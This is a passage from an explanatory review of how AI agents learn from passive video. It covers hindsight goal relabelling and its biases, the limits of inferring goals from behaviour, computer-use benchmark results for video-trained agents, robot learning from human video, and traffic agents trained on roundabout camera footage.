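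| Game | Average human score | Agent with checkpoints only | Agent with checkpoints and game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 4,743 | 37,233 | 58,175 |
| *Pitfall!* | 6,464 | 54,912 | 76,813 |
| *Private Eye* | 69,571 | 98,213 | 98,763 |

The same agent without a video scored nothing in the first two games. With checkpoints, the agent beat the average person without using the player's button presses or the game's own score. But it had to practise with 100 copies playing in parallel, and a firm cannot let an agent make that many mistakes with its invoices. Its score also depended on the player it followed. Agents trained on three different videos of *Montezuma's Revenge* all cleared the first level, but one scored higher than the others.

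### Intentions as questions about the future

In their 2023 work on passive data, Ghosh and colleagues do not decide what the people in a video wanted. They use the video to learn how things would go for someone who wanted any of a large number of things. Their network estimates

V(s, s₊, z)

which is how likely someone is to end up in state s₊ if they start from s and act in the best way to achieve z, with later arrivals counting for less. The candidate intentions, z, are simply states drawn at random from the recordings.

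The video doesn't show actions, so the method looks at each step from s to the next state s′ and calculates

A = r_z(s) + γV(s′, z, z) − V(s, z, z)

where r_z(s) is 1 if the person has already achieved z and 0 otherwise, and γ is a number slightly below 1. If A is positive, the step brought the person closer to z, so training treats it as something that a person with that intention would do. When the clerk's total changes to 1,520, for example, A is positive for the intention "invoice saved at 1,520" and negative for "invoice saved at 1,250".

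An agent then starts its own training with what the network has learned about states. The team tested this in three settings:

- In simulated mazes, agents saw a million frames without actions and then a quarter as many steps with actions and rewards. In one medium-sized maze, the video raised success from 45% to 66%, against 75% for an agent that had actions and rewards for all of the data. In a large maze, it raised success from 18% to 32%, against 42%.
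- In a block-moving task, the videos showed only agents with other body shapes. This method was the only one that learned well from them, and labelling the videos with an inverse dynamics model failed completely.
- For four Atari games, the team used about 90 minutes of YouTube video per game and 30 minutes of labelled play. The method beat all the alternatives in three of the four.

The formula for A cannot distinguish good decisions from good luck, which is a known weakness. If a clerk submits an invoice without checking it and a manager happens to approve it within a minute, that step looks like an excellent way to get invoices approved. Ghosh and colleagues did not find this a major problem, but they tested on mazes and games, which are more predictable than an office.

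### Inferring the goal from one demonstration

*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2025), which appeared at a major machine learning conference in 2026, tries to work out what a particular demonstrator wanted. It starts from a mistake in simpler methods, which infer goals from how long people spend in each state. This gives the wrong answer because some goals take a long time to reach. For example, someone who takes a six-hour flight to a three-hour wedding does not enjoy flights twice as much as weddings.

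Their agent first practises alone, choosing goals in places it has rarely visited and learning to reach them. It then watches one demonstration, τ, and estimates the probability of each goal as

p(g | τ) ∝ p(g) · exp(Σ r_g(sₜ, aₜ) − log Z_g)

The sum measures how well the demonstration serves goal g, and Z_g measures how well behaviour in general serves it. The formula therefore favours goals that the demonstration serves unusually well. If someone flies abroad to a wedding, for example, it favours attending the wedding over taking a flight as the goal, because almost any trip abroad involves a flight but very few end at that wedding.

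The team proved that this procedure identifies the right goal when its assumptions hold, and that a popular alternative, forward-backward representations, can identify the wrong one. In simulations of a four-legged robot and robot arms, their agent imitated demonstrators better than the alternative did. It also did better when the demonstrator was maximising a quantity such as running speed or jumping height, rather than trying to reach a place, but the team first had to add velocity and height to the list of possible goals.

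The demonstrators were all software agents trained to pursue a clear objective well. The proof similarly assumes that demonstrators act almost optimally, apart from some random variation, but people at work often don't.

### How relabelling preserves bad habits

Even when the goal is right, cloning relabelled data can produce a poor policy. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*. They show that the clone chooses actions according to

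π(a | s, g) ∝ p(g | s, a) · β(a | s)

where p(g | s, a) is the chance of reaching the goal after action a, and β(a | s) is how often the recorded people took that action, whatever they were trying to do. The clone therefore favours actions that work, but it also favours actions that are common.

Suppose that clerks want suppliers to confirm a total by the end of the day. Phoning the supplier works 90% of the time and emailing works 10% of the time, but clerks dislike phoning and do it in only 10% of cases. Out of 1,000 cases, they phone in 100 and get 90 confirmations. They email in the other 900 and also get 90 confirmations. Hindsight relabelling gathers the 180 cases that ended in a confirmation. Half of these are phone calls, so the clone trained on them phones half the time.

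| | Share of phone calls | Confirmations |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded clerks | 10% | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% |
| Relabelled clone | 50% | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% |
| Best policy | 100% | 90% |

The clone does much better than the clerks but falls far short of what it could have learned from the records. Relabelling turns the 810 unanswered emails in the records into successful demonstrations of ending the day without a confirmation, so they never count against emailing. Eysenbach and colleagues stress that neither more data nor a larger network solves the problem.

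The clone can also do worse than the people it learned from. Suppose half the clerks want a quick confirmation and always phone, while the other half want a written record and always email. With the same success rates as before, 450 of 500 phone calls bring a quick confirmation, and so do 50 of 500 emails. When asked for a quick confirmation, the clone phones 90% of the time and succeeds 82% of the time, whereas the clerks who wanted one succeeded 90% of the time. Relabelling pools the two groups, so the clone sometimes copies clerks who wanted a written record. Eysenbach and colleagues give a similar example in which pooling reduced performance by about 13%, and they prove that repeating the procedure can make a policy steadily worse.

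If phoning always worked and emailing never did, every confirmation in the records would come from a phone call, and the clone would always phone. The guarantee for the 2019 method therefore covers only environments where an action always has the same result. Lynch and colleagues' desk is close to that, since pressing a button turns on the light every time, but work that depends on other people is not.

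*Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022) found the same weakness in experiments. Hindsight replay performed worse when the agent was also trained to imitate every relabelled action. The paper concludes that imitation can help learning but cannot replace estimating how valuable each action is.

### Learning from the attempts that failed

One remedy is to divide the clone's preference for each action by that action's popularity. The preference is proportional to the action's success rate multiplied by its popularity, so the division recovers the relative success rates. In the example, 0.5/0.1 is 5 for phoning and 0.5/0.9 is about 0.56 for emailing, which restores the true ratio of nine to one. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that a simple modification of relabelled cloning guarantees improvement under some assumptions. But correcting for popularity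 is unreliable for rare actions. If only two clerks in a thousand ever phoned, there would be too few results to estimate phoning's success rate reliably, and if none did, the correction could not be calculated.

Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) use the failures directly in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*. Their agent treats each attempt as a success at reaching wherever it ended up, as usual, but also compares that end state with its original goal. If the two are far apart, it lowers its estimate of how well those actions serve the original goal. A second network estimates the distance by learning which states tend to occur within a few steps of each other, so two points on either side of a wall can count as far apart even if they are close on a map.

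The team tested each half of the method separately on a task that involved steering around an obstacle. The agent got stuck with only positive feedback, improved slowly with only negative feedback, and did best with both. In another test, the team first trained agents to move right regardless of the goal. Agents that learned by plain relabelling never recovered, because each pointless trip to the right counted as a success at reaching somewhere on the right. The agent with negative feedback recovered almost completely.

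*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) applies a similar principle to agents that keep written notes on what they have learned. It records a failed run as a failure at the original task and as a success at the task the agent happened to complete. This raised the share of successes among the recorded runs from half to about two-thirds, and it improved the agents' success rates on every benchmark tested.

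Both methods work only when the original goal is known. Software assigned their agents a goal before each attempt, but recordings of ordinary work don't include the worker's goal. Negative feedback could be applied to the 810 unanswered emails only if somebody had established that the clerks wanted confirmation that day.

Matthews and colleagues avoid this requirement by learning about every goal at once. After each step, their network updates its estimate of how useful the action was for each goal on a fixed list, including goals that the agent neither had nor reached. An unanswered email would then lower the estimate of how useful emailing is for getting a quick confirmation, whatever the clerk's goal was. With 512 goals in Craftax, a survival game, this method was 264 times faster than relabelling each step 512 times. It improved results on hard goals but sometimes harmed them on easy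 ones, because a network that has to learn every goal has less capacity for each. The team fixed this by using the network to guide a second one that concentrates on the current goal.

This method needs a list of goals and a reliable test for whether each has been met. Craftax provides both, but offices rarely do. The agents also learned by playing the game, not from stored records. With stored records, comparing phone calls with emails would be fair only if clerks phoned and emailed similar suppliers. Confounding from such differences is especially serious in medical data.

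Another option is to correct the behaviour before copying it. *Hindsight Planner* (2024) has a language model reflect on a poor attempt and rewrite it as a successful one. This can remove pointless detours, but the agent then learns partly from the language model's idea of how to do the job.

### Can behaviour show what someone wanted?

All of the remedies so far improve how well an agent reaches a given goal, but they do not show that anyone in the recording had that goal. If the clerk mistypes the total as 15,200 and saves it, hindsight relabelling treats the error as the clerk's goal. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between the original goal, the outcome and the relabelled goal. Relabelling uses the outcome as the relabelled goal because the original goal is not available.

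Several researchers have argued that the original goal cannot be recovered without further assumptions about people, even with a better method or more footage.

*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) examines what happens when those assumptions are wrong. People often do unpleasant things for a distant reward, as when a student studies every night for an exam. If a system doesn't allow for plans that long, it may conclude that the student enjoys studying, and recording more evenings would only make it more confident. Workplace logs are vulnerable to this error because they usually cover only part of a job. For example, a clerk who spends March tidying supplier records may be preparing for a June audit that the log doesn't cover.

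*The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard* (Christiano, 2018) assumes that we know what a person would do in every possible situation and have unlimited computing power. We would still have to separate what the person wants from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Better prediction does not help, because a perfect predictor reproduces the mistakes too. Many mistakes are systematic, although they are usually assumed to be random. The clerks in the example email 90% of the time, which doesn't look like random error, so a system that assumes they are nearly rational would conclude that they don't much want a quick answer.

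Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) put this formally in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which represents how the person turns wants into actions. Many different pairs produce identical behaviour. For the clerks, these include:

- They want a written record, and they are good at getting what they want.
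- They want to avoid having a written record, and they reliably do the opposite of what would serve them.
- They want nothing in particular, and emailing is a fixed habit.

No amount of footage can rule any of these out, because they all predict every email correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends, doesn't help either. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and adding "and that is exactly what they wanted" takes almost no more. Absurd explanations are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be, while a realistic account of human wants and weaknesses is probably more complicated.

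Goal inference is still possible despite this result. People infer each other's goals all the time, and usually well enough, because they share assumptions about what humans tend to want and where they tend to go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these assumptions cannot come from the behaviour itself. Wantlin and colleagues accept this when they call the problem inherently under-specified and assume near-optimal demonstrators. A language model that captions videos also uses assumptions, absorbed from human writing. These may often be reasonable, but they are hard to check because nobody has stated them.

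### When the true goal does not matter

An agent often doesn't need to know what the recorded person wanted, because somebody else will tell it what to do. Lynch and colleagues' robot learned which movements close a drawer, and a user who asks for a closed drawer has no need to know whether the operator closed it on purpose or bumped into it. The relabelled goal links the movements to their result, so the policy can produce them when a user asks for that result. The 85.5% success rate shows that this can work well.

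The reply holds when the user can specify the result completely and doesn't mind how the agent reaches it. It is weaker when the method matters. Suppose company rules require a manager's approval for any correction above 200, and some clerks skip it. If the approval leaves no mark on the invoice, recordings with and without it end on the same screen, and relabelling assigns them the same goal. An agent asked for a saved invoice with the right total will skip the approval about as often as the clerks who reached that result did.

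It also fails when two goals, such as matching the purchase order and undoing a typing error, fit the same log but call for different actions on a new invoice.

It also fails when we want the agent to improve on the people it learned from, because somebody then has to decide what counts as an improvement. Phoning was the best policy in the worked example only because we assumed that clerks want a quick confirmation. If they email because the auditors require written evidence, an agent that always phones gets an answer 90% of the time but leaves the firm without that evidence.

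## How well do agents trained on online video perform?

Online video has improved computer-use agents, but agents that could do very little beforehand gained the most. In published tests on one standard benchmark, video raised the share of tasks an agent completed by about 2 to 11 percentage points. The evidence for robots is harder to interpret because developers usually combine videos of people with recordings made on a robot.

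### The benchmark and its current scores

Most computer-use results come from OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on a working desktop computer. In one task, the agent must turn on the "Do Not Track" setting in the Chrome browser, and others involve several applications. A script then checks whether the computer is in the right state. OSWorld-Verified is a later version with clearer instructions and more reliable scripts. According to XLANG's *OSWorld*, the benchmark's official page, people complete about 72% of the tasks, and the best of the early models completed 12%.

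Agents have since outscored people. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results from August 2026, ranks Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which can run code as well as click and type, first with 90.2%. The best model without the option to run code was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with 86.0%. Steel.dev's *OSWorld*, a results tracker updated in October, lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max at 86.1%. Entries differ in their tools and step limits, so small gaps mean little.

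Developers now report results for newer models on OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 much longer tasks. According to Epoch AI, the tasks average about 27 checkpoints each, and an agent can earn partial credit. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% for finishing whole tasks, in a run that used modified tasks and grading.

It is hard to tell whether video contributed to any of these scores. Anthropic describes the training data for Claude Fable 5 as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, but does not mention video. OSAgent, which reached 76% in October 2025, learned by practising on OSWorld's own virtual machines, according to Steel.dev. The 2025 video projects used older and mostly much smaller models, so their results show how much a method adds but are of little use for judging how good agents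 are today.

### Learning from 39,000 tutorials

*VideoAgentTrek* began with searches such as "Excel tutorial" and collected 55,000 candidate videos, about 10,000 hours of footage. Many included talks or slides, so a filter kept only stretches in which a mouse cursor was visible at least 80% of the time. This left 7,377 hours. The project extracted 1.52 million steps from 39,000 of the videos. Each step consists of a screenshot, an action, its details (such as the position of a click) and a short thought written by GPT-5.

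Two models did the labelling. The first found when each action happened and what type it was, and the second worked out the details. Both learned from OpenCUA's labelled recordings, and the first used 154 hours of them.

The labels missed many actions and got the details of others wrong. On held-out recordings, the first model found 76% of clicks and 64% of typing, but only 8% of single key presses, which barely change the picture, so it would probably have missed the clerk's save shortcut. On YouTube videos, it found about 70% of actions, and human reviewers accepted the second model's details for 66% of a sample of 500. If both rates hold for the whole collection, fewer than half of the actions in the videos reached the training data with the right details.

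The team started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model that completed 4.5% of OSWorld tasks. They trained it on 26 billion tokens (small units of text or image) from the videos, then on 8 billion tokens of human demonstrations with reliable labels. They trained a comparison model on only the human demonstrations.

| Training | OSWorld-Verified, 20 steps allowed | OSWorld-Verified, 50 steps allowed |
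|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations only | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| Video, then human demonstrations | 14.1% | 15.8% |

With 50 steps, the video-trained agent completed about 58 of the 369 tasks instead of 34. Only this agent benefited from the extra steps. The team thinks it learned to persist with long tasks because the video trajectories averaged 39 steps.

More video helped, but with diminishing returns. Training on half of the video raised the success rate from 9.3% to 13.3%, and adding the other half raised it by only 2.4 points.

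At the 20-step limit, the human demonstrations and the video each added about 4.8 points. But the video's contribution includes GPT-5's commentary on every step, and OpenCUA's results suggest that written reasoning can help a lot, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of the recorded behaviour from that of the commentary. The video-trained model also had more than four times as much training material.

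### Better labels without human demonstrators

*Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Google researchers, trained a labelling model without recording anyone. The team's software opened live web pages, clicked, scrolled and typed, and saved the screen before and after each action. This produced about 600,000 examples with known actions. By comparison, the team estimates that OpenCUA's recordings took six months and cost more than $32,000, or about $1.45 per task.

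The resulting inverse dynamics model got both the action and its details right in 91.7% of held-out examples, compared with 70.5% for Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72.3% for an earlier labelling system called TongUI. The test examples came from the same automatic browsing, so accuracy may be lower on videos of audio software, for example.

The team then labelled 53,125 YouTube tutorials covering 69 applications and used them to train two small models. For comparison, they also trained both models on the same videos with TongUI's labels. WindowsAgentArena is a similar benchmark for Windows.

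| Model and benchmark | No video | Video with TongUI's labels | Video with labels from Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, OSWorld-Verified | 1.9% | 5.4% | 13.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, OSWorld-Verified | 27.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, WindowsAgentArena | 18.1% | 12.9% | 24.0% |

Poor labels helped Qwen, which had no specialised training in computer use, but harmed UI-TARS, which did. Fairly rough labels had been enough to train a policy in Minecraft, but that policy had no existing skills to lose.

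The Qwen result is the clearest evidence that passive video can teach computer use, because the training data contained only screens and inferred actions, with no human demonstrations or written reasoning. However, some of the 11-point gain may come from the model learning to issue mouse and keyboard commands. UI-TARS, which could already do this, gained 3.8 points. The two video projects can't be compared directly because Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 4.5% before training in one and 1.9% in the other.

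### Looking up a video during a task

An agent can also look up videos while it works, as a person might search for a tutorial, and this requires no further training. Song and colleagues tried this with three larger models. For each task, their system searched YouTube, kept up to three suitable videos and varied how much information about them it gave the model.

| What the model received | Gemini 2.5 Flash | OpenAI o3 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
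|---|---|---|---|
| No video | 19.0% | 21.8% | 43.9% |
| Video frames | 18.4% | 21.8% | 43.9% |
| Frames and actions | 20.1% | 23.0% | 44.4% |
| Frames, actions and written reasoning | 22.0% | 24.3% | 45.5% |

The frames alone did not help any of the models. More than half of each model's total gain came from the reasoning, which Gemini had written afterward. Videos chosen at random made no difference to o3, so the benefit depended on finding a relevant one.

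*Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) argues that an agent usually needs only a few seconds of a tutorial at a time. The paper's system cuts each video into short sequences of actions and has a vision-language model write a goal for each one, which is a form of hindsight relabelling. Before each action, the agent chooses one sequence to follow, or none.

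Relevant YouTube videos were found for 211 of the 361 OSWorld tasks used. With the videos, the agent's success rate on those 211 tasks rose from 46.8% to 50.3%, or about seven more tasks. Across all 361 tasks, it rose from 41.0% to 43.1%. Written tutorials made the agent slightly worse, and transcripts of the videos had almost no effect.

This gain disappeared when the team gave the agent one long demonstration instead of short sequences, stopped filtering out irrelevant actions, or removed the screenshots. With only one video per task, the success rate was 46.9%, almost the same as with no video.

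The improvement was larger on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, where success rose from 47.3% to 51.5%. Most of the benefit came on a site for managing software projects, where success rose from 33.9% to 44.1%. On a discussion forum, where the agent already knew how to do most things, the gain was only 0.4 percentage points. But other researchers had recorded the WebArena videos specifically to cover the skills in that benchmark. This staging may explain the larger improvement, but so could other differences between the benchmarks.

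### Eleven million hours of screen recordings

Standard Intelligence announced FDM-1 in February 2026. It receives continuous video at 30 frames a second and outputs key presses and mouse movements without written reasoning, whereas the other agents look at a screenshot, reason in words and then act. FDM-1's approach suits tasks such as three-dimensional design, in which the user has to watch a shape change while dragging the mouse. The company's video encoder fits an hour and 40 minutes of screen recording into a million tokens.

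FDM-1 predicts the next action from the earlier frames and actions, so it is a policy trained by behavioural cloning. The name is confusing because "FDM" stands for "forward dynamics model", and a forward model normally predicts the next frame.

The company first trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of labelled recordings from contractors. To label a video, this model first fills in the actions it predicts with the highest confidence, then uses them to predict the rest. The company used it to label an 11-million-hour video collection and trained FDM-1 on an unspecified portion of the labelled video.

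Standard Intelligence then compared policies trained on the machine-labelled video with policies trained on the contractors' recordings. Those trained on machine-labelled video did better at hitting targets with the mouse, operating interfaces and remembering symbols, but improved more slowly at typing and verbal memory. The company blames labelling errors for the slower improvement and is considering mixing the two kinds of data.

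Keyboard input was a weak point in other studies too. Song and colleagues' model labelled typing less accurately than any other action, and single key presses were the worst category in *VideoAgentTrek*. This matters for office work, where one wrong digit can make an invoice wrong.

The mouse result doesn't show that passive video can replace paid recording. Training on the contractor data began repeating examples early, so those results stop sooner. The other policy may have done better partly because its material was more varied. The machine labels also depended on contractor data. The contractors recorded 40,000 hours, about 700 times the 55 hours in *CUA-Suite* (2026), which its developers call the largest open collection of expert desktop video.

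The company's other evidence is mainly demonstrations. FDM-1 made a gear in the design program Blender and found a bug in a mock banking app. After training on less than an hour of driving data, it used arrow keys to steer a real car around a block in San Francisco. But the company reports only internal tests and gives no OSWorld score, so we can't compare FDM-1 with other agents.

The announcement mentions film editing, coding livestreams and video game playthroughs found online, but it doesn't name the websites the videos came from or say whether the people who made them agreed to this use.

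### Tutorials are not ordinary work

The YouTube videos in these projects are passive data, because their makers did not record them to train a machine. But most are tutorials, which are demonstrations for people. Their makers usually plan the steps, explain them and cut out the mistakes. The *VideoAgentTrek* team also looked for videos with English captions, a steady picture and few overlays. A recording of the clerk's day would be full of interruptions, half-finished jobs and errors, with no title explaining what each part was for. These projects therefore show that agents can learn from people who are teaching, which is easier than learning from people who are just working.

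It is also unclear how much video would help the strongest agents. Training on video added 11 points for a model that started at 1.9% and about 4 points for one that started at 27%. Claude 4 Sonnet, which started at 44%, gained less than 2 points from consulting videos. Tutorials may add little for models that already score above 80% on this benchmark, although they could help more with unfamiliar software or longer tasks.

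### From human hands to robot hands

A computer-use agent has the same mouse and keyboard as the person in the video, but a robot's body differs from the person's. Its gripper may have two fingers, its arm bends in different places, and its camera records the task from another angle. In their November 2026 survey of robot learning from egocentric video, Wang and colleagues describe how researchers try to overcome these differences.

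The most literal approach converts the video into a robot demonstration. Software first estimates the position of the hand and its joints in every frame. If the camera is worn on the head, turning the head can make a still hand seem to move, so some newer systems, such as HaWoR, also track the camera. They also fill in the hand's path when the hand leaves the picture.

A second step, retargeting, is to find robot movements that do the same job as the hand's. Matching the hand's path perfectly is often not enough. The robot may still drop the object, because the video doesn't show how hard the person gripped or how slippery the surface was. Some methods therefore try to preserve the points of contact between hand and object, and one, SPIDER, uses a physics simulation to find movements that the robot can carry out.

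The training video also needs to look like what a robot's camera would record. A system called Phantom removes the person's arm from the video and draws a robot arm in its place. This can go wrong if the editing changes the object or where the hand touches it.

In their developers' tests, Phantom and a similar system, EgoEngine, controlled robots without training on any robot demonstrations. These are among the strongest results in the survey for human video on its own. Masquerade applied Phantom's approach to egocentric videos of everyday activity, but it also used robot demonstrations. It first pretrained the network that processes the camera images to predict where points on the robot would move next, then kept this prediction as a side task while training the policy on the robot demonstrations. Methods that use no robot demonstrations may still need other preparation. WARPED, for instance,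 requires a separate scan of the robot's workspace.

*Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) describes a system that turns a human video into a robot video, then uses an inverse dynamics model to infer the robot's actions. The model is less accurate than hand tracking at locating the wrist, so the system takes the wrist position from hand tracking and the finger movements from the model. Seven of the eleven real-world tasks have only a human video. But the inverse dynamics model learned from recordings of people controlling the robot remotely, so the method still depends on staged data.

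### Training on people and robots together

Co-training avoids a full conversion by training one policy on both human and robot recordings. EgoMimic (2024), an early example, describes the paths of the human hand and the robot's gripper by their position relative to the camera, so both can train the same network. The robot recordings also teach the network which joint commands to send.

Later systems refine this idea. EgoVLA predicts how a human wrist and hand would move and converts the prediction into robot commands. ACE-Ego-0 gives less weight to actions inferred from human video when they seem unreliable. Wang and colleagues point out that two movements described in the same way may not have the same physical effect.

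Other researchers use human video only to judge a robot's progress. VIP learned from unlabelled first-person video to estimate how close a scene is to a goal, and a robot can use that estimate as a reward. The estimate can be wrong when two scenes look alike but only one shows a finished task.

Wang and colleagues caution that when a study mixes human and robot data, any improvement can't be credited to the human video alone. They recommend that researchers report how much of the video was usable, what the conversion cost, and what additional scans, simulations and robot data they needed.

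In Hsu and Stone's experiments with a robot arm, their method, which added human videos to robot demonstrations, beat an ordinary policy trained on the demonstrations alone. But another method that used the same human and robot videos did worse than the ordinary policy, so whether human video helps depends on the method.

Some of the human data comes from people deliberately demonstrating for a machine, even though no robot is present. MotionTrans records hand movements with virtual reality equipment, and RoboPaint uses gloves, touch sensors and several cameras. This equipment makes the missing information much easier to recover, but it can't help with videos that already exist.

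### Surgical video

According to the survey *World Models* (2026), surgery would be a natural use for passive video because labelling a surgeon's actions is prohibitively expensive. SurgWM, one of the systems it describes, learns latent actions from raw surgical video, much as Genie did from platform games. Given one of these action codes, it generates video of what would happen next. Somebody would have to link the codes to a robot's commands before they could control it. According to *SurgTransfer* (2026), SurgWM's developers did not investigate whether the codes carry over from one surgical setting to another.

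*Cosmos-H-Surgical* (2025) goes as far as training a robot policy, but it infers actions from generated footage. The team first adapted a video-generating model to surgery, using 2,447 expert-annotated clips from eight types of operation. They then adapted it to a particular robot and task, and used it to generate new videos of that robot at work. An inverse dynamics model, trained on the robot's own recorded movements, labelled these videos with actions so they could serve as extra training data for the policy. The surgical footage helps the system generate realistic scenes, but the link between those scenes and the robot's commands comes from the robot's recordings.

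*Surgical WAM* (2026) uses unlabelled footage more directly. It trains a single network to predict both future frames and future actions. The network learns first from surgical video without action labels, then from a fixed number of labelled demonstrations. Because that number is fixed, researchers can measure what the unlabelled video adds, which they can't do in many of the mixed robot studies.

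None of these systems is close to replacing a surgeon. *World Models* describes autonomous surgical planning as an aspiration, and for now the field concentrates on simulation, training and assistance.

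## What can agents learn from surveillance cameras?

Surveillance footage is closer to ordinary work than online tutorials are, and there is a lot of it. The Next Web's *Why video is the first frontier* says hundreds of millions of cameras are already installed. Researchers have shown that agents can learn from such a camera in at least one setting, road traffic.

Behbahani and colleagues call their system Video to Behaviour, or ViBe. They trained it on 850 minutes of video of the Dutch roundabout, supplied by the city of Purmerend. They built its agents to drive the other cars in simulations for testing self-driving cars. Road tests are expensive and dangerous, but a simulation is only useful if the other road users in it behave realistically. Writing rules for those road users by hand takes a lot of work, and the rules don't carry over well to new places or capture how much people vary.

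### From video to tracks

ViBe first calibrates the camera by working out where each point in the picture lies on the ground. Engineers usually do this by filming a checkerboard, but the team had no access to the camera. They marked the same landmarks in the video and in a satellite image, corrected the distortion of the lens, and calculated the relationship between the two views.

Next, an existing image-recognition network draws a box around each object. The team keeps only cars, buses, trucks, bicycles and pedestrians, and assumes a fixed height for each type in order to place every box on the map.

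Tracking then joins the boxes from successive frames into a path. ViBe starts a track when boxes overlap in more than five detections in a row, and predicts where on the map the object will be next. A second network checks whether a box near that spot looks like the same object. If nothing matches, ViBe tries to match boxes by overlap, and then by distance. The team trained the second network without human labels by assuming that two pictures from one short track showed the same object and that two pictures taken far apart in time showed different ones.

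The team checked the tracks by labelling 43 journeys by hand and comparing ViBe with two other trackers. The identity score measures how consistently a tracker recognises an object as the same one throughout its journey.

| Tracker | Tracks found (true number: 43) | Identity score |
|---|---|---|
| Box overlap only | 400 | 51.1% |
| Deep SORT | 129 | 68.1% |
| ViBe | 97 | 70.5% |

ViBe still broke the average journey into more than two pieces. The full video yielded about 10,000 car tracks, and the team discarded any that contained a collision or an implausible speed as tracking errors. Most of them probably were, but the same rule would also remove a real crash, which a simulation for testing self-driving cars ought to include.

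### From tracks to drivers

The team rebuilt the roundabout in a game engine. At each moment, the simulator gives an agent 64 readings of its surroundings, like those from a laser scanner, along with its speed, its heading, its distance from its goal and the exit it should take. The team set the goal by hindsight relabelling, treating the last point on the recorded track as the place the driver meant to reach. That assumption is safe here because most drivers leave a roundabout by the exit they intended to take.

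Behavioural cloning can learn from these tracks, but its small errors add up. An agent that drifts slightly off line reaches a position that no recorded driver was in, chooses a worse action there, and drifts further. ViBe therefore builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which the agent practises in the simulator while a second network, the discriminator D, tries to tell its driving from the recorded driving. The two networks compete over

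min over π, max over D of E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_rec[log(1 − D(s, a))]

where D(s, a) is the estimated probability that action a in situation s came from the agent, and the two averages run over the agent's driving and the recorded driving. The agent's reward is −log D(s, a). If the discriminator is 90% sure that a manoeuvre is the agent's, the agent earns about 0.1, and if it is only 10% sure, the agent earns about 2.3.

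At the start of training, an agent drives so badly that the discriminator always detects it, and the reward gives it little to learn from. The team's version, Horizon GAIL, starts the agent at a random point on a track recorded from real traffic and lets it drive for one step, then adds one more step after every 100 rounds of training. Another network estimates the rewards that would have followed, so that the agent doesn't learn to plan only one step ahead.

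The team compared Horizon GAIL with behavioural cloning, ordinary GAIL and PS-GAIL, a variant that gradually increases the number of cars the policy controls. They ran four simulations of 4,000 time steps each and measured how closely the distributions of the cars' speeds and positions matched the real ones, how often cars collided, and how often they missed their exit. Horizon GAIL did best overall and had the fewest collisions. Behavioural cloning did well compared with ordinary GAIL and PS-GAIL, which the team attributes to the large amount of data, but its cars soon strayed from plausible paths.

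The test videos were recorded at different times but at the same roundabout, so the results don't show that the agents could handle another junction. The policy also controlled only the cars. Pedestrians and other road users followed their recorded movements, so they couldn't react if a car moved differently than it had in the video.

Roadside cameras often lose sight of vehicles, so *Aligning Microscopic Vehicle and Macroscopic Traffic Statistics* (2026) learns a driving policy from incomplete tracks together with statistics about the traffic as a whole. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) compares eight models of motorway drivers in simulation. The models learned from data crashed or left the road much more often than the rule-based ones, and three long-established formulas for following the car in front looked more like real driving. The comparison did not cover ViBe's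 roundabout, but it means developers can't assume a learned driver is more realistic than a hand-written one.

### Why hands are harder than cars

ViBe needs no inverse dynamics model, because its policy controls a car by moving it. If xₜ is the car's position on the map at moment t, the action is

aₜ = xₜ₊₁ − xₜ

A good track therefore already contains the action labels. The driver's hands and feet are out of sight, but the car's movement shows their combined effect. Cars also keep their shape, mostly stay in view and follow the road.

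Suppose a warehouse ceiling camera covers 20 metres of floor with a picture 1,920 pixels wide, or about one centimetre per pixel. A car in that picture would be more than 400 pixels long, but a packer's hand would be about nine pixels across and a finger about two, too coarse to show a grip. The packer's back or a box would often hide the hands completely. Someone who packs at one bench for an hour also hardly changes position, so a tracker like ViBe's would record almost no action.

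The simulator is another obstacle. ViBe's agents could practise in one with a very simple model of motion, but an agent learning to pack would need one that models how cardboard bends and objects slip.

Commercial systems for fixed cameras can be useful without learning to do the work they record. The Next Web describes a model from Lumana, a company whose software processes more than a billion images a day from over 50,000 cameras. The model learns what is normal for each camera and flags departures from it, so it can detect that a packing line has stopped, but it doesn't learn how to pack. Robot developers who want recordings of factory work have put cameras on the workers instead. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes textile workers in Karur, India, who wear cameras and smart glasses to record their hand movements. Agents have learned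 to drive simulated cars from a fixed camera, but on this evidence, teaching a robot manual work from existing security footage looks like a proposal.

### Campus footage and home videos

People can also use footage for purposes that those in it never expected. Two well-known cases involve software for detecting and tracking people, which an agent like ViBe's needs before it can learn any behaviour. The first is the dataset DukeMTMC. Behbahani and colleagues scored ViBe's tracker with measures from the paper that introduced the dataset.

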